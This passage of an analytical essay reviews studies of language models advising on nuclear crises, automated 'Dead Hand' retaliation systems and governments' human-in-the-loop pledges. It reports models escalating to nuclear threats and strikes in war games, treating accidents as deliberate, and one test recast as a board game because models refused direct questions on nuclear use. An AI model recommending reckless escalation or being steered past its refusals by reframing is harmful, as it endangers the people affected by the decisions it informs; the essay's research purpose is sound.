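| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 (64%) | 5 of 14 (36%) | 2, both by accident |

The column for tactical use slightly overstates how often models fired nuclear weapons. Payne's scale ranks two threats against cities above tactical use, so the column also counts models that made such a threat without firing a nuclear weapon. He says that on three occasions in the tournament, players made strategic threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

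Only one of the three full nuclear wars was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions said that the opponent was about to strike first. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level, and the accident rule raised it to full nuclear war. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical strikes, which its written reasoning described as "strictly limited" to military targets. (Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war, but his main text makes clear that it did not.)

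The other case shows how the accident rule can distort the lessons of a game. Gemini predicted a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 chose one, a final warning, but the accident rule turned it into full nuclear war. Payne treats the war as a disastrous failure of prediction, although Gemini's forecast of its opponent's choice was much better than the outcome suggests.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. The models also tended to treat an opponent's accident as deliberate. This resembles the danger that Posen and Sagan described, although in these games the program gave the opponent no evidence that could have distinguished an accident from a deliberate escalation.

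### Deadlines, concessions and the figure of 95 per cent

GPT-5.2's behaviour differed more than the other models' between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical nuclear level in one of its six appearances and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six. In one game, the side with more territory after turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", and won with a limited nuclear strike.

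The deadline is a plausible cause, but the games with deadlines also had different stories. Those stories included a coming first strike and a plot to overthrow the player's government, while the open-ended games were about alliances and a changing balance of power. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. A cleaner test would run the same story with and without a deadline. This would be worth doing because a launch-under-attack decision has a very short deadline, and a model may have been judged cautious based on tests without one.

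None of the models chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times (about 7 per cent of choices). Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The game's rules may explain much of this behavior. The side that escalated further gained territory, territory decided the winner, and the published victory conditions did not count civilian deaths. Players were told in one scenario that backing down would make their allies defect, and in another that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Threats against cities also gained little territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use a small one. A model that followed these incentives would look reckless even if it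 would advise a real president much more cautiously. The rules explain less of the behavior of sides that were certain to lose anyway, since conceding would hardly have worsened their result.

Payne's paper reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games and, elsewhere, that at least one side reached the tactical nuclear level in 95 per cent of games. Both can be true, since each figure represents 20 games out of 21.

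At most about 11 per cent of the models' choices were at the tactical nuclear level or higher, so neither figure means that models chose nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. The 329 turns contained 658 choices, of which 616 came before the last turn of a game. Payne counts 28 of those 616, or less than 5 per cent, at the tactical level or higher. His count leaves out the 42 choices made in last turns, which included some of the most extreme. If all 42 had been at that level, the total would be 70 out of 658.

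### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked models for a single recommendation at a time. It used 151 scenarios written at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. About half concern escalation in a crisis. The others concern arms control, whether a country should build nuclear weapons, and what to do about another country's nuclear programme.

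The researchers varied which real country the model was advising and added sentences about the threat to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The two nuclear options together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, also Chinese. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Nuclear use made up under 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude never recommended it.

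The models' advice varied greatly by country. They recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this variation may sensibly reflect policy, since Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But the study cannot show whether an answer accurately reflects a country's doctrine or merely a stereotype, and officers who used a model to predict an opponent would need to know which.

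The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer all five times they were asked on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, but this seems to have had little effect. Five matching answers is a demanding test, because a model that gave its usual answer 84 per cent of the time on every prompt would pass only about 43 per cent of the time.

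If that described these models, at least four of the five answers would have agreed on more than 80 per cent of prompts, but they did so on 67 per cent. The models must therefore have been fairly consistent on some questions and very inconsistent on others. On 24 per cent of the escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not know that asking again might remove the nuclear threat from the list.

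Consistent models were not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it recommended both no escalation (58 per cent) and nuclear use (1.9 per cent) more often than any other model. Caution in a crisis also did not carry over to other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

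### Why the two studies differ

Payne found tactical nuclear use in most games, while Jensen and colleagues found nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers. The results differ partly because Payne counts games and Jensen and colleagues count answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so each contained about 32 choices. If every choice had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, and the choices were independent, about 48 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear use. In practice, one nuclear strike makes another more likely, so the real calculation is more complicated.

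The difference in nuclear use between Payne's games and the benchmark is fairly small when measured per choice, but the difference in nuclear threats is larger. About 44 per cent of the choices in Payne's games that were followed by another turn were at some nuclear level, compared with 8 to 23 per cent of answers in the benchmark. However, Payne's scale has a lower nuclear threshold, because it counts even a statement that nuclear weapons are under consideration.

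The goals were different too. Payne's players were trying to beat an opponent under rules that rewarded escalation, while models in the benchmark only had to give a recommendation, which was not scored. The same model might well give milder answers in the benchmark than it would when trying to win Payne's game.

The lists of options also make restraint look rarer in Payne's study than in the benchmark. In the benchmark, "no escalation" covers everything from talks to doing nothing, and models chose it often. Payne split restraint into eight kinds of concession and a return to the starting positions, but gave models no option to hold their position and talk. A model that neither escalates nor concedes therefore counts as restrained in the benchmark, but as failing to make concessions in Payne's study.

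Neither study had a human comparison group, so the results can show that models differ from each other and that their advice changes with the question, but not that a model gives worse advice than a general would. Human players under Payne's rules might also have used nuclear weapons, as Bracken says experienced officials did in Proud Prophet.

The benchmark is probably the better guide to how a model would rank options once, since planners present leaders with a short list to compare. Payne's games are more informative about a crisis in which both sides keep asking for advice, react to each other, and are running out of time. A president would need an adviser that does well in both situations.

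### Changing the advice by changing the prompt

If models escalate too readily, better instructions from users might fix this. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this idea with the game that Rivera's team had built. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, partly because its developers had done relatively little to make its answers safe. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The researchers ran the game ten times under each condition.

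One change was to the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cut the average score by 38 per cent, and lowering it almost to zero cut it by 48 per cent. The other change was to add a few sentences to the prompt:

- A short summary of research on escalation cut the score by 8 per cent.
- An instruction to think about balancing objectives against unwanted reactions cut it by 28 per cent.
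- An instruction to think about ways to de-escalate cut it by 57 per cent.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. This conclusion seems too strong for a result from one small model. Their scoring also does not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that surrendered immediately would score very well. The de-escalation prompt reduced nuclear actions to zero, but from only about six in ten games with eight countries each.

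The temperature result may help explain the inconsistent answers in the benchmark. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, so a lower setting would probably have made the five answers agree more often. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and officers using a low setting would not see how close the model had come to recommending something else.

Wording can also increase nuclear recommendations. When the benchmark's prompts included one added sentence about a threat to the country's survival and another mentioning a strategic nuclear strike, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations rose by about 8 percentage points, and the rates for GPT-5.2 and GLM rose by about 4. The other five models showed no significant change. In a real crisis, a frightened officer might type similar sentences without meaning to influence the model's advice.

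Changing the language of a prompt can have a larger effect, even though it is less relevant to the decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country in the last round of a simple game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the game with no risk of retaliation. The prompts were in English, Japanese, French or Portuguese, and did not mention civilians or morality.

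When the country was winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. With the two sides level, the figures were 93 and 17 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53 to 13 per cent when its side was winning. But five other models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch in most runs in every language.

The language of the reasoning seems to matter more than the language of the question. When Touchent told Claude, in English, to write its analysis in Japanese, Claude recommended a launch in 37 per cent of runs, compared with 93 per cent when he told it to write in English. The Japanese reasoning mentioned moral consequences and civilian lives more often. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings shaped the model's associations. This is plausible, but no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and he could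 not inspect the training data.

In the same test, Claude recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs when given no instruction about how to reason, and in 93 per cent when told to write out its analysis in English. Elbaum and Panter found that extra reflection reduced escalation, but they had told their model to reflect on risk. Asking a model to think harder is therefore not a reliable safeguard, because the result depends on what it is told to think about.

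Touchent's game is too artificial to show how often a model would recommend a real nuclear strike. The opponent could not retaliate, and Touchent presented the decision as a board game because some models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. The game does show that testing a model in one language may be a poor guide to its behavior in another. This could matter to an alliance whose members work in several languages, or to two opponents who each trust tests in their own language.

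Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies with newer ones, which may behave differently. But Payne found that his models resembled earlier models from the same companies in a simpler game, so some tendencies may persist. A command would also add its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change the advice. It would have to test the exact system it planned to use, in the languages and under the time limits it expected, and again after every update.

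### Using models to look for gaps in a plan

A model that is unfit to advise a president in a crisis might still help the officers who write plans years earlier. Mistakes do much less harm at that stage, because a planner can reject a silly suggestion in a few minutes. Inconsistency could even be useful, because a planner who asks a model several times which situations a plan has missed would want different answers.

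Payne makes a related argument for using models in simulations. They can play thousands of games, which would be far too expensive with human players, and researchers could use these games to test alliance commitments or look for ways that deterrence might fail. He adds that this works only if researchers first find out where the models reason like humans and where they don't.

One of his games contains a small example of what a planner would want from a model. In the first-strike story, intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the enemy was about to attack. A separate briefing described the country's intelligence on that enemy as moderate, with significant gaps. In its written reasoning, Claude pointed to the gaps and warned that acting on flawed intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent. Its first move was to return its forces to their starting positions. People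 miss contradictions like this in long documents, and finding them doesn't require the model to decide anything.

Jensen and colleagues also repeated a sample of the benchmark's questions with "none of the above" as an extra option, and models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. In arms control, where the original choice was to cooperate or not, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The original list, which experts had written and others had reviewed, lacked this fairly obvious option. Overall, the models mostly added conditions to existing options, and at least one expert judged that 28 of the 40 alternatives came closest to the option the model usually chose anyway.

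Language models might be more useful for checking how alert procedures interact than for inventing new options, since apparently nobody had checked those interactions before Maultsby's flight in 1962. An alert plan with 200 steps has 19,900 pairs of steps and more than 1.3 million groups of three. Software could read through them all, which no staff could do. False alarms would be a problem, as they are in missile warning. If a model flagged only 1 per cent of the groups of three, officers would still have about 13,000 to check.

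Models might also overlook the same things as the planners. Their training data include a great deal of Cold War strategic writing, which planners have read too. Running one model 1,000 times is different from asking 1,000 people, because every run can repeat the same mistake. This is a particular problem when predicting what an opponent will do, where a plan is most likely to depend on an assumption that everyone on the staff shares.

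Old war plans would make a poor test because a model's training data probably includes accounts of what happened next. A model asked to find the weaknesses of SIOP-62, for example, might well mention Berlin because the data covers the crisis that followed. In a fairer test, experienced planners would write a fictional plan with known gaps hidden in it, then give it to several models and to a human staff. They could count how many gaps each group found and how much time officers lost on problems that weren't there. None of these studies has tried this, although it would be cheaper than most of them and closer to the work planners do.

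## Automated retaliation and the credibility of nuclear threats

An automated retaliation system launches nuclear weapons, or passes on the authority to launch them, by preset rules when it detects an attack or loses contact with the country's leaders. It would take some or all of the decision away from people, whereas a president who takes bad advice from a language model still makes the decision. The Soviet Union built a version that left the last step to officers, North Korea has put an "automatic" strike into law, and two American analysts want a US system. An enemy may find a threat more believable if nobody can decide against carrying it out. That could help a country deter an attack, but there is now some evidence that it could also help a country that is invading another.

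### Why giving up a choice might help

Suppose country A has promised to use nuclear weapons if country B invades A's ally, and B invades anyway. A's leader can keep the promise, in which case B's surviving missiles destroy A's cities, or break it and lose the ally. Breaking it is far less bad for A. B can work this out in advance, so it has good reason to doubt the promise.

B's doubt has to be very strong, though, before it can safely ignore the threat. Suppose the invasion is worth 10 to B if A does nothing, and retaliation would leave B 1,000 worse off. B then gains on average only if the chance of retaliation is below about 1 per cent. A system that raised B's estimate of that chance from half a per cent to 2 per cent would change B's decision, even though B still thought the threat was almost certainly a bluff.

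The commitment argument is that a state can benefit from being unable to choose. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel will win, unless the other driver has just done the same. Leaders have milder ways to limit their own choices, such as public promises or pre-delegating launch authority, but *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that with these methods someone must still choose to launch. It quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter, who writes that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

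A threat of automated retaliation is hard to make credible because a leader who installs such a system has every reason to keep a secret way of stopping it, and the enemy knows that. The leader also has to tell the enemy about the system and convince them that it is on. If the enemy doesn't believe this, the leader has accepted the risk of a false launch without making the threat more credible.

An enemy might also doubt retaliation because it hopes to kill the leaders or cut their links to the forces first. This was the problem that worried Soviet planners, and pre-delegation is meant to address it. Automation looks more useful here, since it has to replace only an order that the leaders would have given anyway.

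### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

Soviet engineers devised Perimeter, which Americans often call Dead Hand, in the 1970s, and it came into service in 1985. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked up to the point where officers took over, and Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes the launch itself:

1. Someone activated the system, presumably the senior leadership in a crisis.
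2. Sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, such as radiation, shaking ground and a jump in air pressure.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed launch authority to duty officers in a protected bunker. Beudot puts their number at three.
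5. Command missiles took off and broadcast launch codes by radio to the surviving long-range missiles, which could then fire even if their own crews were dead.

The public learned of Perimeter largely through Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command. In a New York Times article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), he wrote that US intelligence had tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart on 13 November 1984. The launches looked like an ordinary test but were an exercise of the system. The first was probably a command missile that sent the launch signal to the second.

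Blair wrote that thousands of warheads could launch "automatically" if the top commanders were dead. That describes the last step, in which missiles launch on a radio signal without action by their crews, but it leaves out the officers in the bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter semi-autonomous, which seems more accurate. It resembled the authority that Eisenhower gave his commanders, with a machine checking whether the conditions applied. Perimeter's officers would have had physical evidence of an explosion as well as silence from the capital.

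It is hard to say how much choice those officers had. They could presumably have refused to launch, but they would have been in a bunker after a nuclear explosion, with no word from Moscow, and their only job was to launch. They also would have had little way to tell an all-out attack from a single stray missile or an accident with a Soviet warhead.

WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired magazine article in which two Soviet insiders, Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces, and a man named Zheleznyakov, say that Perimeter was there to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who receives a warning like Petrov's may feel that he must launch before the missiles land or lose the chance to retaliate. If he knows that retaliation will happen even after his death, he can wait to see whether the warning is real.

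This is a good argument. Automation here gives a person more time to judge, whereas the usual objection is that it gives them less. Perimeter also waited for explosions, which shake the ground, so sunlight on clouds could not have set it off even if it fooled a satellite. The Soviet government kept the system secret, so it can't have done much to frighten Americans, which also fits Yarynich's account. However, people who worked on such a system have reason to remember it as a calming influence, and no good public evidence shows that it ever changed what a Soviet leader did.

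Little is known about Perimeter's current state. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* takes its claim from the same 2009 Wired story, which relied on an interview with Yarynich. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that the system may still be active in some form. The public evidence supports little more than that, and it doesn't show whether Russia still relies on officers for the last step or has added any machine learning.

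### North Korea and the fear of decapitation

North Korea has more reason than the Soviet Union did to fear a decapitation strike, an attack on its leaders. Its arsenal is small, Kim Jong Un alone decides on nuclear use, and South Korea openly plans precision strikes on the North's missile launchers and command posts.

A North Korean law from September 2022 responds to this fear. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, it provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers the command system, following an "operation plan decided in advance".

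The clause refers to a plan but not to a machine, so "automatically" may only mean that officers should fire without waiting for a new order. The trigger is more worrying than the automation because the command system only has to be in danger, and a conventional air raid on a radar or communications site could meet that condition. South Korean pilots might attack such a site just to protect their own aircraft, much as NATO pilots would have done in Posen's imagined war, but North Korean officers might interpret the attack as the start of a decapitation strike.

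North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026, and South Korea's government released a copy in May. Fox News (Sinkewicz, 2026, *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*) and The News International (*North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, 2026) were among the outlets that soon reported that the new text required a nuclear strike if a foreign enemy assassinated Kim.

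The text of North Korea's revised constitution doesn't seem to support the reports. Article 89, as translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026), gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and says that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organisation. The article permits delegation but doesn't require it, and it doesn't mention assassination or an automatic strike. (The institute's commentary says at one point that he "should" delegate, but the translation beside it has "may".) The reports probably confused the new article with the 2022 law. North Korea put the revised constitution online in November, and according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026), the official text confirmed the changes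 already known.

Analysts disagree about how much is new. The institute calls Article 89 North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says it very probably only publicises an arrangement that has existed for years. Both could be right, since the 2022 clause only makes sense if somebody other than Kim can act on the plan. Nobody outside North Korea knows whether Kim has delegated any authority. Delegating it would give officers a power they could use against his wishes.

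Other governments might respond to the same fear in the same way. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game with 580 players to study how people handle a nuclear crisis when a cyberattack could disable a command system. Players who learned that their own system was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, but the vulnerability encouraged them to pre-delegate authority or to automate. Schneider and colleagues were more worried about players who could break into the enemy's system, because they became overconfident and attacked enemy nuclear forces more aggressively.

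A war game makes automation look less risky than it is, because the players never have to live with a system that might misfire. Automation is also a questionable remedy for a command network vulnerable to hacking, because hackers who can get into the network may also be able to get into the software that replaces it.

### The proposal for an American system

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argue in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) that the US command system may now be too slow for a president to think about an attack and get an order out. The system dates from a time when Soviet missiles would have come from deep inside Soviet territory, which left time to react. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles have since cut that time, a problem Lowther and McGiffin call "attack-time compression". An enemy that believed the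 system was too slow might be tempted to strike first. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct US forces according to responses that leaders had chosen in advance.

They returned to the subject five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. They ask whether the present system would let a president make a timely and accurate decision to retaliate, and answer, "We do not know." They add that, since their first article, China and North Korea have built up their arsenals and Russia has made repeated nuclear threats. They describe AI as only a partial answer. This is more modest than the position Field (2019) attributed to them in *Strangelove redux*, that they wanted to give AI control of the launch button.

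Lowther and McGiffin's question is fair, but more Chinese warheads don't by themselves shorten the warning time. The United States also doesn't need to fire before an attack lands, because its submarines at sea would survive. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that submarines are no use without an order, and that the links carrying the order are the fragile part. That is true, but it is a reason to consider better links, airborne command posts or perhaps pre-delegation before a machine that decides whether to retaliate.

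The comparison with Perimeter is also a little misleading. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, so it did not address short warning times. A system that has to act within those few minutes must rely on satellites, radars and the computers that process their data, so it would be exposed to false alarms like those that officers rejected in 1979 and 1980. A system that waits for explosions would be safer, but it wouldn't need to be fast.

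Schwartz and Horowitz add that an enemy might hack the system, and that speed can be dangerous. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, before anyone could step in. The market recovered, but the destruction from a nuclear strike could not be reversed. They find that nearly all scholars, including those who are fairly optimistic about other uses of AI in nuclear systems, see a substantial risk in removing people from the decision to launch.

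### Could automation help an invader?

Perimeter, the North Korean law and the American proposal all have a defensive purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether automation would also make an aggressor's threats work better, so they presented a hypothetical crisis to members of the British public and members of parliament (MPs).

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has a treaty commitment to defend. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at the UK and other European countries as soon as NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he announces that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike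 aircraft, so that a computer makes the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

According to the preprint *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), the first sample, in September 2023, was 800 members of the public, with about 400 reading each version. In February 2024, about 1,060 more people read a toned-down text that left out the sentences about who makes the final decision. In October 2024, 117 MPs read both versions of this second text in random order.

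| Effect of automating the threat | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | None (about 39% either way) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

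In the first sample, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat were strongly opposed to defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported using missiles or aircraft, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to alarm people into supporting higher military spending, which would hurt Russia in the long run. They found no significant effect on this support, perhaps because any nuclear threat already alarms readers about as much as possible.

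The commitment argument predicts that people will believe an automated threat more and therefore be readier to give in. Only the first sample showed both effects. The second sample believed the threat more but was not clearly readier to give in, while the MPs were readier to give in but did not believe it more. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz simplify these results when they introduce the experiment as showing that automated threats were both more credible and more effective.

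The result for MPs is the most interesting because they are closest to power, but it is also the least certain. Nine points in a sample of 117 is ten or eleven people. If automation had no effect on any of the three questions in the table, and the answers were unrelated, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of at least one result this strong (*p* ≈ 0.02). Reading both versions may also have prompted some MPs to think they ought to answer differently, but then they would probably have changed their estimate of the danger too, and they didn't.

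Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome because they were less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The second explanation would be a problem for the commitment argument, because automation would then work by giving MPs an excuse to back down rather than by convincing them that the machine would carry out the threat.

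The survey also removed the hardest part of a real crisis by telling respondents as a fact that the system was on. A real prime minister would have an uncertain intelligence report, would know that the Russian leader had an obvious motive to bluff, and would suspect him of having kept an off switch. This uncertainty would probably weaken the effect, though Schwartz and Horowitz think it could add to the fear. The experiment also does not show how NATO would respond over weeks, for example by sending troops without the missiles and aircraft that would trigger a launch. It does show that an aggressor might reasonably hope to gain from automating a threat, which is worrying even if that hope turned out to be wrong.

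### How reliable would it have to be?

Suppose that a country has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of suffering a nuclear attack, and automated retaliation would halve it by making an attacker more certain of punishment. The system then prevents one attack every 2,000 years on average. If a false launch is as bad as an attack, the system is worth having only if its yearly chance of a false launch is below 1 in 2,000. More generally, let *a* be the yearly chance of attack, *r* the share of attacks that the system prevents, *f* its yearly chance of a false launch, and *k* the cost of a false launch compared with that of an attack. The system helps if:

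*f* < *ra* / *k*

The assumption of equal losses is doubtful. An attack might be limited to a few bases, while a false launch by a system built for all-out retaliation would start an all-out war. If a false launch is ten times as bad as the average attack, the limit falls to 1 in 20,000.

Counting deaths in both countries can remove the benefit of automation. Suppose the two countries are the same size and, without automation, an attacker would always succeed in preventing retaliation, so each attack destroys one country. If automation halves the number of attacks but each one destroys both countries, the expected number of deaths is the same, even if the system never makes a mistake. A government that cares only about its own people would still want automation.

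The other country may also build a system. If it is equally reliable, two machines could start a war by mistake, and the limit for each falls to 1 in 4,000. (This assumes that the first country was never going to attack, so the second system prevents nothing.) The machines might also set each other off, for instance if one reacts when the other side's forces go on alert. If that adds a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of war, the yearly chance of each machine starting a war on its own must stay below about 1 in 6,700.

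The assumption that automation would halve the risk of attack is probably too optimistic for a country like the United States, whose submarines already make retaliation very likely. If automation prevented only 5 per cent of attacks, the limit would be 1 in 20,000, even with equal losses and no rival system. A country with a small arsenal and one indispensable leader could gain much more, which may be why automated retaliation appeals to North Korea. But it may also have the least reliable sensors and the fewest people to test them.

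No government could confirm from experience that its system met any of these limits. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a false launch is below 1 in 2,000 a year, it would need about 6,000 years of operation without one. Perimeter has apparently not launched by mistake since 1985. Even if it had been switched on for all 41 years, that record would show, with the same confidence, only that the yearly chance of a false launch is below about 7 per cent. Engineers can estimate the risk from tests of the parts, but their estimate will leave out faults that nobody has thought of.

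## What keeping a human in the loop does and does not secure

Seven nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons or of decisions to use them. A state that keeps this commitment cannot build a system that launches weapons by itself. This matters because no government could prove from experience that such a system was reliable enough. But none of the statements clearly forbids using software to write the assessment of an attack or rank a president's options, and people who approve a machine's advice sometimes add very little judgement of their own.

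### In, on and out of the loop

The usual definitions of a human in, on or out of the loop come from debates about weapons that can select their own targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the Pentagon decided in 2012 that a human is in the loop if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A human on the loop can stop an automated action, but the weapon can attack without their input. If the human is out of the loop, the system runs without human involvement.

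The easiest way to tell whether an operator is in, on or out of the loop is to ask what happens if he does nothing. Suppose a computer classifies a signal as a missile attack and prepares a retaliatory strike. If the strike launches only after the operator approves it, he is in the loop. If it launches after three minutes unless he cancels it, he is on the loop. If he cannot cancel it, he is out of the loop.

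Nuclear use involves more than one decision, however. Someone or something has to judge the warning, draft the options, choose one, send the order and fire the missiles. A person can be in the loop at some of these stages and absent from others. Perimeter kept officers in the loop for the launch, but they would have relied on its sensors to establish that the country was under attack and its leaders were dead. A promise to keep a human in the loop therefore means little unless the government specifies at which stages.

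A person's role can also change without any change to the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a June 2025 policy memo, warns that an officer who defers too readily to software may end up only monitoring its decisions, even though the procedure still gives the officer authority to make the final decision.

US policy on conventional weapons avoids the phrase "in the loop" and asks instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). "In the loop" suggests that someone controls a weapon from launch to impact, which is rarely possible. The policy may be changing, because President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update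 it in a memorandum of 5 June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

### What each government has promised

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" sets the strictest requirement in any of the pledges because it covers the warning and advice that come before a decision.

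The Trump administration repeated the promise in May 2026 but dropped the words "all actions critical to". It said it would keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" these decisions. The new version could be broader, since officials can no longer exclude an action by calling it uncritical. It could also be weaker, since one person somewhere in the process might be enough to satisfy it. The drafters may also have cut the words only to shorten the sentence.

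Congress chose narrower wording in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, under which AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of" the president's decisions. This principle applies to carrying out an order but not to the advice behind it. Biden and Xi's statement of November 2024 instead covers "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

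In a working paper in August 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that the working paper never mentions AI. France cited the working paper again in its 2026 national report. In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised "human political control of our nuclear weapons" however it uses AI in its strategic systems.

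The other pledges are looser:

- China, in a white paper of November 2025, wants people to take "ultimate responsibility" and to keep weapons under human control so as to prevent unauthorised actions. Responsibility is a weak requirement by itself, because a leader can be responsible for a decision he barely understood.
- Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (in an unofficial translation).
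- India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control".
- Pakistan supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and wants all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. It has also endorsed the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI, which repeats the phrase "informing and executing".

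Military officers have discussed using AI to write threat assessments and to rank options. The table applies these texts to both uses.

| Statement | What people must control | AI-written threat assessment | Machine-ranked options |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2022; joint paper with Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Allowed with a person involved | Allowed with a person involved |
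| US, May 2026 | Informing and executing the decision | Allowed with a person involved | Allowed with a person involved |
| US Congress, Section 1638 | Executing the decision | Allowed | Allowed |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Allowed | Allowed |
| Britain, AI strategy, 2022 | The weapons, politically | Allowed | Allowed |
| China, 2025 | Weapons systems, with ultimate responsibility | Allowed | Allowed |
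| Russia, 2026 | The "field of nuclear weapons", in a decisive role | Allowed if human judgement stays decisive | Allowed if human judgement stays decisive |
| India, 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Pakistan | Employment decisions, meaningfully | Probably allowed | Depends on "meaningful" |

These are readings of short public texts, and a government's secret instructions may be stricter. Even the pledges that cover "informing" leave open how much the human must do. A human is in the loop whether an analyst studies the satellite data and writes the assessment herself, checks a draft written by software, or clicks "approve" after ten seconds.

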